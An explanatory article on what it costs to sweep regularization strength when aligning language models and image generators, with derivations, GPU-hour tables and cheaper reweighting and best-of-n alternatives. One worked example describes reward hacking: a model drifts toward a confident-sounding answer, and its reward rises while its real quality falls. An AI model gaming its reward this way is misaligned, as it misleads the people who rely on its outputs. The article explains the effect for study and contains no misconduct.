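# The cost of sweeping regularization strength when aligning large generative models, and the cheaper alternatives

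## What regularization strength does in alignment training

Alignment training adjusts a working generative model so that its outputs better match what people prefer. It rewards the model for preferred outputs and penalizes it for drifting from the model it started as, called the reference model. The regularization strength, written β, is the weight on that penalty. Training at one value of β produces one aligned model, and a larger β keeps that model closer to the reference.

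No formula gives the right β for a new model and a new dataset, so developers usually run a sweep, training a separate aligned model at each candidate value and comparing the results. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo et al., 2024) describes this as the standard approach for language models, and *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh et al., 2026) describes the same practice for image generators. Both groups looked for a substitute because every candidate value requires its own training run.

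### Generative models as distributions

Given a prompt x, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A language model is therefore a probability distribution over responses, and running it draws a sample from that distribution.

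Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, define a distribution differently. During training, a network receives images with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, x_T, and removes some of it at each of T steps until a clean image, x_0, remains. Each step samples from a Gaussian distribution whose mean the network computes. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts T at roughly 100 to 1,000. Sampling is easy, but the probability of a particular image is hard to compute because many noisy paths lead to the same image, and the calculation must include them all.

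### The objective and its optimum

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to give each output a score r. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the generative model to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is the average over outputs that the model π produces, and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. For one prompt it is the sum over all responses of π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that programmers usually build the penalty into the score itself: a response earns r − β·(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)), and a standard algorithm such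 as PPO (proximal policy optimization) maximizes that sum.

The best possible distribution under this objective has a simple form. For a single prompt,

π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes three lines. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Putting this expression for r into the objective, for any candidate π whatever, makes π_ref cancel and leaves

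J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so J has exactly one maximum, at π = π_β. For images, the sum over responses becomes an integral, and Manujith and colleagues show that the result still holds.

Dividing the probability of one response by that of another cancels Z and leaves the reference model's odds between the two times exp(reward gap/β). So β is the extra reward that multiplies a response's odds by e, or about 2.7. A response that the reference model never produces keeps probability zero at every β.

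### A worked example

For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, e and e², which gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their sum, 2.15, gives the optimal probabilities. The same calculation gives the other rows.

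| | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| β = 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

With a regularization strength of β = 10, a full training run produces a model that behaves almost exactly like the one it started from. At β = 0.1, the model gives the same answer every time.

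Reward models measure quality imperfectly, so a small β can reduce quality as well as variety. Suppose that C merely sounds confident, and that careful readers would give B a 1 and both A and C a 0. The average quality by those readers' scores is then the probability of B. As β shrinks, this average rises from 0.30 to 0.38 at β = 1, then falls to 0.27 at β = 0.5 and eventually to near zero, while the mean reward rises throughout. This is reward hacking, in which the model scores higher on the reward while getting worse at what the reward was meant to measure.

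Drift makes such errors both more likely and more harmful. A reward model learns from a limited set of outputs, and Rafailov and colleagues say a main reason for the penalty is to keep the model being trained near the outputs on which the reward model's scores are accurate.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization models to different KL distances from their starting model and asked people to judge the summaries. According to Liu and colleagues, the ratings improved at first as drift grew, then declined as the models overfitted the reward. A year earlier, Ziegler and colleagues had found that more drift brought higher reward but less natural text. Both experiments measure drift in KL, so they don't establish which β a developer should set. They make it likely that an intermediate value is best, but the training reward alone can't be used to find it because it keeps rising after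 human ratings peak.

### Direct preference optimization

Much alignment training now skips the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the same objective and rearranges the formula for its optimal model to give the reward, r(y) = β·log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Any model therefore defines a reward function, up to the constant β·log Z. That constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared.

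The comparison itself follows the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It sets the probability that raters prefer response y_w to response y_l at σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Putting the model's own implied reward in place of r gives the DPO loss for one labeled pair:

−log σ( β·[ log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ] )

Training lowers this loss by making the preferred response more probable, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. β now sets how large a shift in probability corresponds to a given strength of preference, rather than weighting an explicit penalty term. If 73% of raters prefer y_w, the reward gap is about 1, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73. With β = 0.5, the bracketed term has to reach 2 nats to match that gap, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 7. With β = 0.1, it has to reach 10 nats, a factor of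 about 22,000. Even that shift can be small per token, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and 10 nats over 100 tokens averages 0.1 nats each.

DPO can't be applied directly to diffusion models because its loss requires the probability of a finished image. Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023 to address this. As Lai and colleagues explain, the method replaces the distribution over images with the distribution over whole denoising paths, from x_T to x_0, and penalizes the KL divergence between path distributions. Jensen's inequality then bounds the loss over a full path by an average over single steps, so training can pick one step at random. Sampling paths that end at a given image from the model would take too much compute, so the method adds noise to the image instead.

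What remains is a comparison of prediction errors. Let d_w be the aligned model's squared error in predicting the noise added to the preferred image, minus the reference model's error on the same noisy image, and let d_l be the same difference for the rejected image. The loss is then

−log σ( −β·T·ω_t·(d_w − d_l) )

with ω_t a weight that may vary from step to step. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) presents the loss in these terms. The model lowers it by getting better than the reference at denoising preferred images, or worse at denoising rejected ones.

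Reinforcement learning on diffusion models makes a similar substitution. In DPOK, one such method, the penalty is β times the sum of the KL divergences at the individual denoising steps. This sum is an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024, *Alignment of Diffusion Models*). The penalty therefore applies to drift during denoising even where the finished images would look no different.

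### Why the value cannot be known in advance

The optimum depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β. If every reward in the worked example were multiplied by ten, β = 10 would give the same distribution that β = 1 gave before. Reward models have no natural unit, so a β that suited one is little guide to the β another needs. DPO fixes the unit, since its implied reward gaps are log-odds of preference, but the size of those gaps still depends on the data. They are much larger when raters nearly all agree than when raters are divided.

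Regularization strengths are not comparable across algorithms. For language models, Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts, and reported that they had not meaningfully tuned it. For images, *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps the original settings of three methods: 5,000 for Diffusion-DPO, 5,000 for Diffusion-KTO (which learns from single good-or-bad labels instead of pairs) and 0.001 for DSPO, a relative of DPO. The value can also change with the model. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) uses 0.001 for DSPO on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5,000 on the larger SDXL.

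β multiplies different quantities in DPO and Diffusion-DPO, so a β of 5,000 in Diffusion-DPO does not hold the model 50,000 times more tightly than DPO holds a language model. In DPO, β multiplies a difference of log-probabilities summed over a whole response, which can easily reach several nats. In Diffusion-DPO, it multiplies a small difference between two prediction errors. The reported β is also larger for the same loss if the code folds T and ω_t into it, or averages the squared error over the image instead of summing it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaging divides the summed error by 16,384, the number of entries in the compressed image at the usual resolution. These differences may explain why Diffusion-DPO on this model did best near β = 1 in *SIPO* (2025), where it fell far below the untrained baseline at very small values and declined slightly at β = 10.

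The best regularization strength depends on the model, even when the algorithm is fixed. *Linear-DPO* (2026), a variant of Diffusion-DPO, tests strengths of 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. By PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference, the best setting was 250 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 500 for SDXL. However, the gap between the best and worst settings was only 0.0032 on scores of about 0.22, and the scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell, rose and fell again above 250, so some of the ordering may well be noise.

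Small sweeps on language models show equally small differences. For a model that writes nursing notes, *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) compares β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity was lowest at β = 0.05, at 13.98 against 14.20 and 14.12 for the other two values, but each figure has a spread of nearly 3. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which covers 22,267 queries, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 raised the share of confident false answers from 7.16% to 7.64%. Theory predicts a rise, but the small size of this one suggests that changing β within a sensible range sometimes has little effect, and that the serious damage comes from being wrong by a factor of ten or more.

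A much smaller change can sometimes ruin a run. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) reports examples from two image tasks. When the task was to render legible text, the run at β = 1 collapsed after its peak, while runs at 8 and 12 stayed stable and improved slowly. Stronger regularization is expected to be more stable, although this result rests on one run per value. The pattern reversed on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. Every run at β = 4 peaked between steps 170 and 240 and then declined, while none at β = 1 collapsed.

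### Learning rate and number of steps

The formula for π_β describes the optimum, but real training runs stop after a fixed number of steps. How far they get depends on both β and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Lambert recalls in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, an RLHF textbook chapter, that DPO caught on only after people found that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, with 64 pairs per update. The diffusion runs in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* used about 2 × 10⁻⁵, with batches of 2,048, for 1,000 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 600 on SDXL.

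These settings interact with β through the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines the direction and size of each update. At the start of training, the aligned and reference models are identical and the gradient is proportional to β. Under plain gradient descent, a smaller β therefore makes training start more slowly, even though its optimum is farther from the reference model. Optimizers such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, remove most of this effect by rescaling each update by the recent size of the gradients. Later in the run, if β is large, a modest shift in probability is enough to make the loss on a pair small, so that pair soon stops contributing much to the gradient.

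Lambert describes the KL distance in DPO as static, fixed by β, and considers β easier to tune there than in reinforcement learning, though the best value still depends on the model and the data. β does fix the distance at the exact optimum, but most preference datasets label each pair only once, and a model flexible enough to fit every pair can always lower its loss a little by widening the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs. How far the model drifts therefore depends partly on when training stops, and stopping early can limit drift much as a larger β would. In *SIPO*, Diffusion-DPO's performance fluctuated widely during training and dropped noticeably after 4,000 steps. The same paper compared β values at a fixed training duration and found a peak near β = 1, but a longer run could well favor a larger value.

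## What a sweep costs, and how the cost grows

Because β interacts with the learning rate and the length of training, a fair comparison may have to vary all three. The compute cost of a sweep is therefore a product:

sweep cost = strengths × combinations of other settings × seeds × (updates + sampling + evaluation)

The terms in brackets make up the cost of one run. Updates are the calculations that change the model's weights. Sampling means generating new outputs during training, which reinforcement learning requires and DPO does not. Evaluation means generating test outputs from the finished model and scoring them. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training data. Repeating runs with several seeds shows how much of the gap between two settings is due to chance.

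Testing six regularization strengths takes 6 runs with one learning rate and one seed, or 54 runs with three learning rates and three seeds. Collecting the preference data, training the reward model and producing the reference model cost the same however many strengths a developer tries.

Developers usually report compute in GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours the job ran. The amount of computation in a GPU-hour depends on the chip. Nvidia's H100, for example, has about three times the peak speed of the older A100 for the arithmetic these jobs use.

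### Updates

*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, uses a common rule to count operations. A language model with N parameters performs about 2N operations to process one token in a forward pass. Training on that token takes about 6N, because computing the gradients adds another 4N or so.

In DPO, the model being trained takes 6N operations per token and the reference model takes another 2N, for a total of 8N. For a model with 14 billion parameters and a preference pair of 1,000 tokens, that is about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations. The reference model's probabilities don't depend on β or the learning rate, so a developer can store them in the first run and reuse them throughout the sweep. This saves up to a quarter of the update operations in every later run.

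The rule leaves out the compute used by attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones. That compute grows with the square of the sequence length, so long responses take more compute per token than short ones.

The best public record of the compute used in real sweeps is *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* by Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026). They trained five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open language models, across a grid of β values and learning rates. Dividing their H100-hours by the number of configurations gives the approximate GPU time per run.

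| Parameters | Configurations | Training per run | Evaluation per run | Whole sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 10 | 23 | 41 | 644 |
| 1.7 billion | 10 | 32 | 36 | 671 |
| 4 billion | 18 | 99 | 40 | 2,510 |
| 8 billion | 15 | 105 | 33 | 2,078 |
| 14 billion | 17 | 165 | 36 | 3,423 |

Training time grew about sevenfold while the parameter count grew 23-fold, probably because small models leave much of a GPU's capacity idle. Among larger models, training time grows closer to proportionally with parameter count. In *RVPO* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning method for combining several rewards, 300 training steps on eight H100s took about 2 hours at 3 billion parameters, 4.5 hours at 7 billion and 8 hours at 14 billion.

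The dataset can affect the compute a run needs as much as the model does. Mahadik and colleagues repeated part of their grid on a smaller preference dataset, where a run of the 14-billion-parameter model took about 18 GPU-hours, compared with 165 on the main dataset. The main dataset has 4.3 times as many pairs. The remaining factor of about two is probably due to longer responses, since the length limit was 4,096 tokens for the main dataset and 2,048 for the smaller one.

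### Sampling

Sampling often uses most of the hardware in reinforcement learning, even though a model with N parameters takes 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on it. This is because the GPU has to read all the weights from memory for each new token, whereas an update processes every token of a finished response at once.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 80 GPUs for a typical run, 64 to sample responses and 16 to update the model. Sampling therefore took 80% of the GPUs, although by the rule above it would account for only a quarter of the operations.

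The split of compute between generating responses and then training on them varies between models of similar size. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, generation took 1.58 GPU-hours and the update took 2.12 for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 9.93 and 4.11 for an Olmo 3 model with 7 billion.

Sampling takes even more compute when a model learns to do tasks on a computer, because each attempt involves many actions in a simulated desktop. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes such training with 2,000 virtual machines running in parallel. A 1,000-step run took about 23,040 GPU-hours for a model with 35 billion parameters and 61,440 for one with 397 billion. Generating the attempts accounted for most of this, and the GPUs that update the model spent much of their time waiting.

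For image generators, the compute needed to generate an image depends on the number of denoising steps. Each step takes one forward pass, or two with guidance, a standard technique that runs the network both with and without the prompt. An image made in 50 steps with guidance therefore takes 100 forward passes.

Diffusion-DPO, which trains on one random step per image, avoids this computation. It uses the equivalent of about four forward passes per image: one for the reference model and three for the forward pass and gradients of the model being trained. A reinforcement learning method that generates its own images needs the 100 passes first. Updating the model at all 50 steps adds at least 200 more, although training on only some of the steps can reduce this.

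### Scoring and memory

Reinforcement learning also requires scoring each output. A reward model the same size as the main model adds 2N operations per token, and the KL penalty adds another 2N for the reference model. PPO usually trains a value model as well, which predicts the reward from a partly written response and is used to estimate which tokens did better than expected. If all four models are the same size, each generated token takes about 18N operations: 2N to generate it, 4N for the reward and reference models, 6N to update the main model and 6N to update the value model.

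These models also have to fit in memory together. A common training setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages, while a model that only scores outputs needs about 2 bytes. At 14 billion parameters, DPO needs 224 gigabytes for the model being trained and 28 for the reference model, which requires at least four 80-gigabyte H100s. PPO would need about 504 gigabytes. These estimates exclude the intermediate results that training has to store.

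Many recent methods drop the value model to save compute and memory. The best known, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

Memory requirements determine the minimum number of GPUs a run needs. A sweep can use the same GPUs for one run after another, so it needs more hardware only if the developer wants results sooner.

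### Evaluation

In the sweeps by Mahadik and colleagues, evaluation took 29% of all GPU-hours. The GPU-hours needed to evaluate each run hardly changed with model size, so evaluation took more than training for the smallest model and 18% of the total for the largest. Their evaluation was unusually thorough, with eleven benchmarks, two language models as judges, and tests after about every tenth of training. Lighter evaluation takes much less compute. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports about six hours on one GPU to evaluate a model, plus 10 to 30 minutes for a chat benchmark.

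Mahadik and colleagues found that loss on held-out preference pairs, which takes almost no compute to measure, is a poor substitute for these tests when choosing a run. On a scale where 0 is the best configuration in the grid and 1 is the worst, the configurations with the lowest loss averaged between 0.50 and 0.62, depending on which benchmarks counted. Skipping the tests therefore saves money but may lead a developer to pick a mediocre setting.

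### An image generator: SDXL

When Manujith and colleagues aligned SDXL with Diffusion-DPO, one run took about seven days on two A100s, or 336 GPU-hours. They convert this to 1.89 × 10²⁰ operations by assuming that the GPUs ran at 50% of peak speed throughout. If the GPUs actually averaged 30%, the run performed only 1.13 × 10²⁰ operations but took the same time and cost the same amount, so GPU-hours are a better basis for estimating the price.

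The main experiment covered six strengths from 500 to 10,000, for a total of about 2,016 GPU-hours. Testing four more values at the lower end of the range brought the total to about 3,360.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) assume a price of $2 per H100-hour in *Olmo 3*. At that price the six runs cost about $4,000 and all ten about $6,700. An A100 normally rents for less than an H100, so these estimates are probably high.

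The calculation covers only training. Evaluating the images with automatic metrics would add less than 0.2% to the compute. Testing one strength on 500 prompts, with 50 denoising steps and guidance, takes 50,000 forward passes, while a training run that uses all 30,000 of its permitted steps, with 128 pairs per step, takes the equivalent of about 31 million. Evaluation would be a larger share of the total cost if people judged the images instead.

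A joint sweep is much more expensive. Manujith and colleagues used one learning rate for all their SDXL runs. Trying three learning rates with three seeds each would increase the number of runs from six to 54, which would take 18,144 GPU-hours and cost about $36,000. On two GPUs, the runs would take just over a year.

### Language models

For a language model with 14 billion parameters, the figures from Mahadik and colleagues imply about 200 GPU-hours per DPO run, including evaluation. Trying three values of β at a single learning rate would take about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. Trying each β at three learning rates would take about 1,800 GPU-hours, and running each combination with three seeds would take about 5,400, or nearly $11,000.

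Their results suggest that trying several learning rates is worth the compute. Among the models with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst configurations differed by about 295 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which means the best would win about 84.5% of head-to-head comparisons with the worst. DPO improved the starting model by only 176 points, and the worst configurations scored below it.

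In the same sweeps, β = 0.01 scored best at every model size on the main dataset when all the benchmarks were counted. Because 0.01 was the lowest value in the grid, the true optimum may be lower, and finding it would take further runs. The sweeps also used only one seed per configuration, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Measuring how much results vary by chance takes a lot of compute in reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues ran the same recipe three times, at up to 16,000 GPU-hours per run, and found that the estimated final success rate on math problems could differ by about 0.02 between runs. If the success rates for two values of β differ by less than that, we can't tell which value is better from one run of each.

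*Olmo 3*, which describes a family of fully open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives costs at a larger scale. Training the first version of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at the assumed price. About nine of those days went to post-training, which covers everything after the model has learned to predict text. The first stage of post-training was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Trying four learning rates at this stage, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, used 36,864 GPU-hours, or about $74,000.

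DPO used much less compute. A sweep of learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job, or at most 1,152 GPU-hours per candidate. Reinforcement learning was the most compute-intensive stage. After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, using 112,896 GPU-hours.

The next table shows what six runs of various kinds would cost. It includes *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which reports 240 to 288 GPU-hours per run on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The single price of $2 makes the rows comparable, but the amounts are rough because the chips range from the A100 to the much faster and more expensive GB200.

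| Training run | Source | GPU-hours per run | Six runs | Cost of six at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 14 billion parameters, 300 steps | *RVPO* | 64 | 384 | $770 |
| DPO with evaluation, 14 billion parameters | Mahadik and colleagues | 201 | 1,208 | $2,400 |
| Reinforcement learning, 8 billion parameters | *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* | 288 | 1,728 | $3,500 |
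| Diffusion-DPO, SDXL | Manujith and colleagues | 336 | 2,016 | $4,000 |
| DPO, 32 billion parameters | Ettinger and colleagues | up to 1,152 | up to 6,912 | up to $14,000 |
| Long reinforcement learning, 8 billion parameters | Khatri and colleagues | 16,000 | 96,000 | $190,000 |
| Computer-use training, 397 billion parameters | *CUA-Gym* | 61,440 | 368,640 | $740,000 |
| Extended reinforcement learning, 32 billion parameters | Ettinger and colleagues | 112,896 | 677,376 | $1.35 million |

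Sweeping six values of regularization strength costs thousands of dollars for preference training with DPO or Diffusion-DPO, and hundreds of thousands or more for long reinforcement learning runs. Repeating the last run in the table six times would cost about half as much as the whole first version of the model.

Projects use more compute than their successful runs alone. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) reports about 1,850 GPU-hours for its experiments, but about 4,500 for the full project, including preliminary and failed runs. Mahadik and colleagues likewise exclude jobs that crashed or that they canceled. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the compute for eight reinforcement learning runs at β = 10⁻⁴, each lasting up to a week on one GPU. It omits the exploratory runs at β = 10⁻³, so its figure doesn't show how much compute went into comparing strengths.

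### Which settings developers sweep

Liu and colleagues and Manujith and colleagues present the β sweep as standard practice, but recent reports more often describe a sweep of the learning rate. Ettinger and colleagues name only the learning rate when they break down the cost of their sweeps, though they also mention "other hyperparameters". *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) tuned GRPO over three learning rates and two sampling temperatures, which control how random the generated responses are. One pass through one of its datasets took 277.6 H100-hours, and the final run made five passes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used β = 0.1 throughout.

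Cost is sometimes the stated reason for limited tuning. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, scaled its method to a 405-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs. It limited the search over settings because of the expense and ended reinforcement learning early for lack of compute.

These examples are too few to establish how common β sweeps are, but they suggest that many developers take β from earlier work and use their tuning compute for other things. For those developers, a way to explore β with less compute would add a search they currently skip and save little or no compute.

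### The growth of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning used to be a small final stage of training. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Their own study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including a single 100,000-hour run on a model with only 8 billion parameters.

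The share of compute that one alignment run uses determines whether a sweep is feasible. When one run uses 3.75% of pretraining compute, six runs use 22.5%, which is a lot but possible. If each run were ten times larger and pretraining stayed the same, six runs would use 2.25 times as much compute as pretraining. A developer who has committed a large part of a budget to one run can't repeat it for several values of β.

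However, many of the largest runs have no β to choose because they leave out the KL penalty. Khatri and colleagues omit it, as do several of the large-scale training reports they follow. Their rewards come from checking whether answers to math problems are correct, which is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. But ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 GPU-hours, kept the penalty for stability. The growth of reinforcement learning therefore makes β sweeps require more compute only for developers who still use the penalty.

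### Whether the cost is prohibitive

A sweep over regularization strength for SDXL costs about $4,000, which is a minor expense for a company that trains image generators. Manujith and colleagues call such sweeps "prohibitively expensive," but for SDXL that is an exaggeration, since they work at a university and trained ten SDXL models themselves to test their method. Mahadik and colleagues ran their much larger study partly on a public supercomputer in Dresden, so academic groups can run such sweeps if they have access to a shared cluster.

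For a small group with its own hardware, waiting is the bigger problem. Six SDXL runs would occupy two A100s for six weeks, and a new dataset or reward model could require repeating the sweep.

Sweeps over the longest reinforcement learning runs are prohibitively expensive. The *Tulu 3* team lacked the resources to finish even one run at 405 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues argue that dependence on large-scale experiments shuts most academic researchers out of this work. Developers usually respond by choosing settings on smaller models. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, developed their recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to their 32-billion-parameter model.

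OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not routinely publish the GPU-hours of their alignment runs, how many values of β they try, or how many runs fail. The increases reported for o3 and Grok 4 are ratios without absolute amounts. These companies probably never run a full β sweep on their largest models, but this is not documented.

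## Reweighting samples from the reference model with a reward

The optimal distribution π_β depends only on the reference model, the reward and β. A developer who has a reward model can therefore estimate how the ideal aligned model would behave at any β without training one. The developer draws samples from the reference model and gives more weight to those with higher rewards, a method called importance weighting.

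### One batch for every strength

For a single prompt, the developer draws n responses y_1, …, y_n from the reference model, scores them and gives each one the weight w_i = exp(r(y_i)/β). For any quantity f, such as a quality rating, the average under π_β is then approximately

Σ w_i·f(y_i) / Σ w_i

Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the need to know Z, which is why statisticians call this estimator self-normalized. Its small bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

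β appears only in the weights. Moving to another strength means recomputing n exponentials, with no new responses or scores, so one batch serves every β.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, 1,000 draws from the reference model contain about 600 A's, 300 B's and 100 C's. At β = 1 their total weights are 600, 815 and 739, so B has 38% of the weight. At β = 0.5 the totals are 600, 2,217 and 5,460, and B's share is 27%. These shares match the quality scores careful readers would give the ideal model at those strengths.

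The best β can be found directly from the same batch. As 1/β increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and reward among the outputs of π_β. Average quality peaks where this covariance reaches zero, because outputs with higher reward then no longer tend to have higher quality. In the example, this happens at β ≈ 1.12.

For an image generator, such a batch takes much less compute than a sweep. Drawing 100 images for each of 500 prompts, at 100 forward passes per image, takes 5 million passes. One full-length Diffusion-DPO run on SDXL takes the equivalent of about 31 million, so the batch uses about a sixth of the compute of one run and less than 3% of a six-value sweep. Scoring the images takes additional compute.

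### Effective sample size

The estimate is only as good as the number of samples that carry real weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

which equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. Dividing by n gives the usable fraction of the batch. At β = 0.5 in the example, the average weight is 8.28 and the average squared weight is 315, so the usable fraction is 8.28²/315, or 22%.

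| β | Weights of A, B and C | Usable fraction | Effective samples out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 1.1, 1.2 | 99.5% | 995 |
| 1 | 1, 2.7, 7.4 | 56% | 561 |
| 0.5 | 1, 7.4, 54.6 | 22% | 217 |
| 0.1 | 1, 22,026, 485 million | 10% | 100 |

The fraction levels off at 10% because the reference model produces C, the highest-scoring response, 10% of the time. A real language model spreads its probability over an enormous number of long responses, so its highest-scoring response may have a probability close to zero.

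For a large batch, the usable fraction is at most exp(−KL), where KL is the drift of π_β from the reference model. The inverse of the fraction is the average of π_β/π_ref under π_β, which is at least exp(KL) by Jensen's inequality. At a drift of 5 nats, at most one sample in 148 is usable, and at 10 nats, at most one in 22,000. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025) also describes the number of samples required as growing exponentially with KL.

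The effective sample size of an actual batch can also be misleadingly high. In the example, a batch of ten draws has about a 35% chance of containing no C. At β = 0.1, nearly all the weight in such a batch goes to the B's. Three B's give an effective sample size of 3, which looks acceptable even though the ideal model would answer C every time. Reweighting can't give weight to a response that the batch doesn't contain, so a developer should distrust its results at small β even when the measured effective sample size is adequate.

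### Best-of-n

The weights can also be used to generate outputs. Drawing one of the n responses with probability proportional to its weight gives a sample that approximately follows π_β. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces this procedure as soft best-of-n and proves that its KL gap from π_β shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The gap is at most log(1 + CV²/n), where CV² is the variance of the weights divided by their squared mean. The usable fraction is 1/(1 + CV²), so for a given n, it and this bound determine each other. With n = 16 in the example, the gap is at most 0.05 nats at β = 1 and 0.20 nats at β = 0.5.

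Small β requires many more samples. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bound in the same paper guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 nats with 16 samples at β = 0.5, about 134 at β = 0.25 and about 55,000 at β = 0.1. These are worst-case numbers, and many reward distributions need fewer samples.

As β approaches zero with n fixed, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n, which always returns the highest-scoring response. Here n itself controls the strength. At n = 1 the output comes straight from the reference model, and a larger n brings more reward and more drift. The drift is at most

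log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Earlier papers treated this formula as exact, but later proofs showed that it is an upper bound.

For continuous rewards, best-of-n sampling is exactly the KL-regularized optimum for the reward log F(y), with β = 1/(n − 1), where F(y) is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the best-of-n probability of y as its reference probability times n·F(y)^(n−1), and F(y)^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1)·log F(y)).

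That reward depends only on how responses rank. Multiplying every score by ten changes how strongly a given β regularizes but leaves best-of-n unchanged, so a good n may carry over between reward models better than a good β does. But no fixed formula converts the best n into the right β for training on the raw scores.

Even so, best-of-n can come very close to the ideal tradeoff. In the three-response example, best-of-16 has a mean reward of 1.81 and a drift of 1.62 nats. The ideal model with the same mean reward (β ≈ 0.36) has a drift of 1.60 nats.

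*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, a variant that follows π_β more closely. It draws n responses, where n is one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the one with the highest reward. If u is a response's reward percentile, between 0 and 1, this multiplies the response's probability by (μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)), which is close to the exponential weighting in π_β. At equal mean reward, the drift exceeds the optimum's by at most 0.007 nats. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using the method to move between regularization strengths instead of fine-tuning a new model for each. However, the closeness to π_β holds for reward percentiles, so the method has the same conversion problem as best-of-n.

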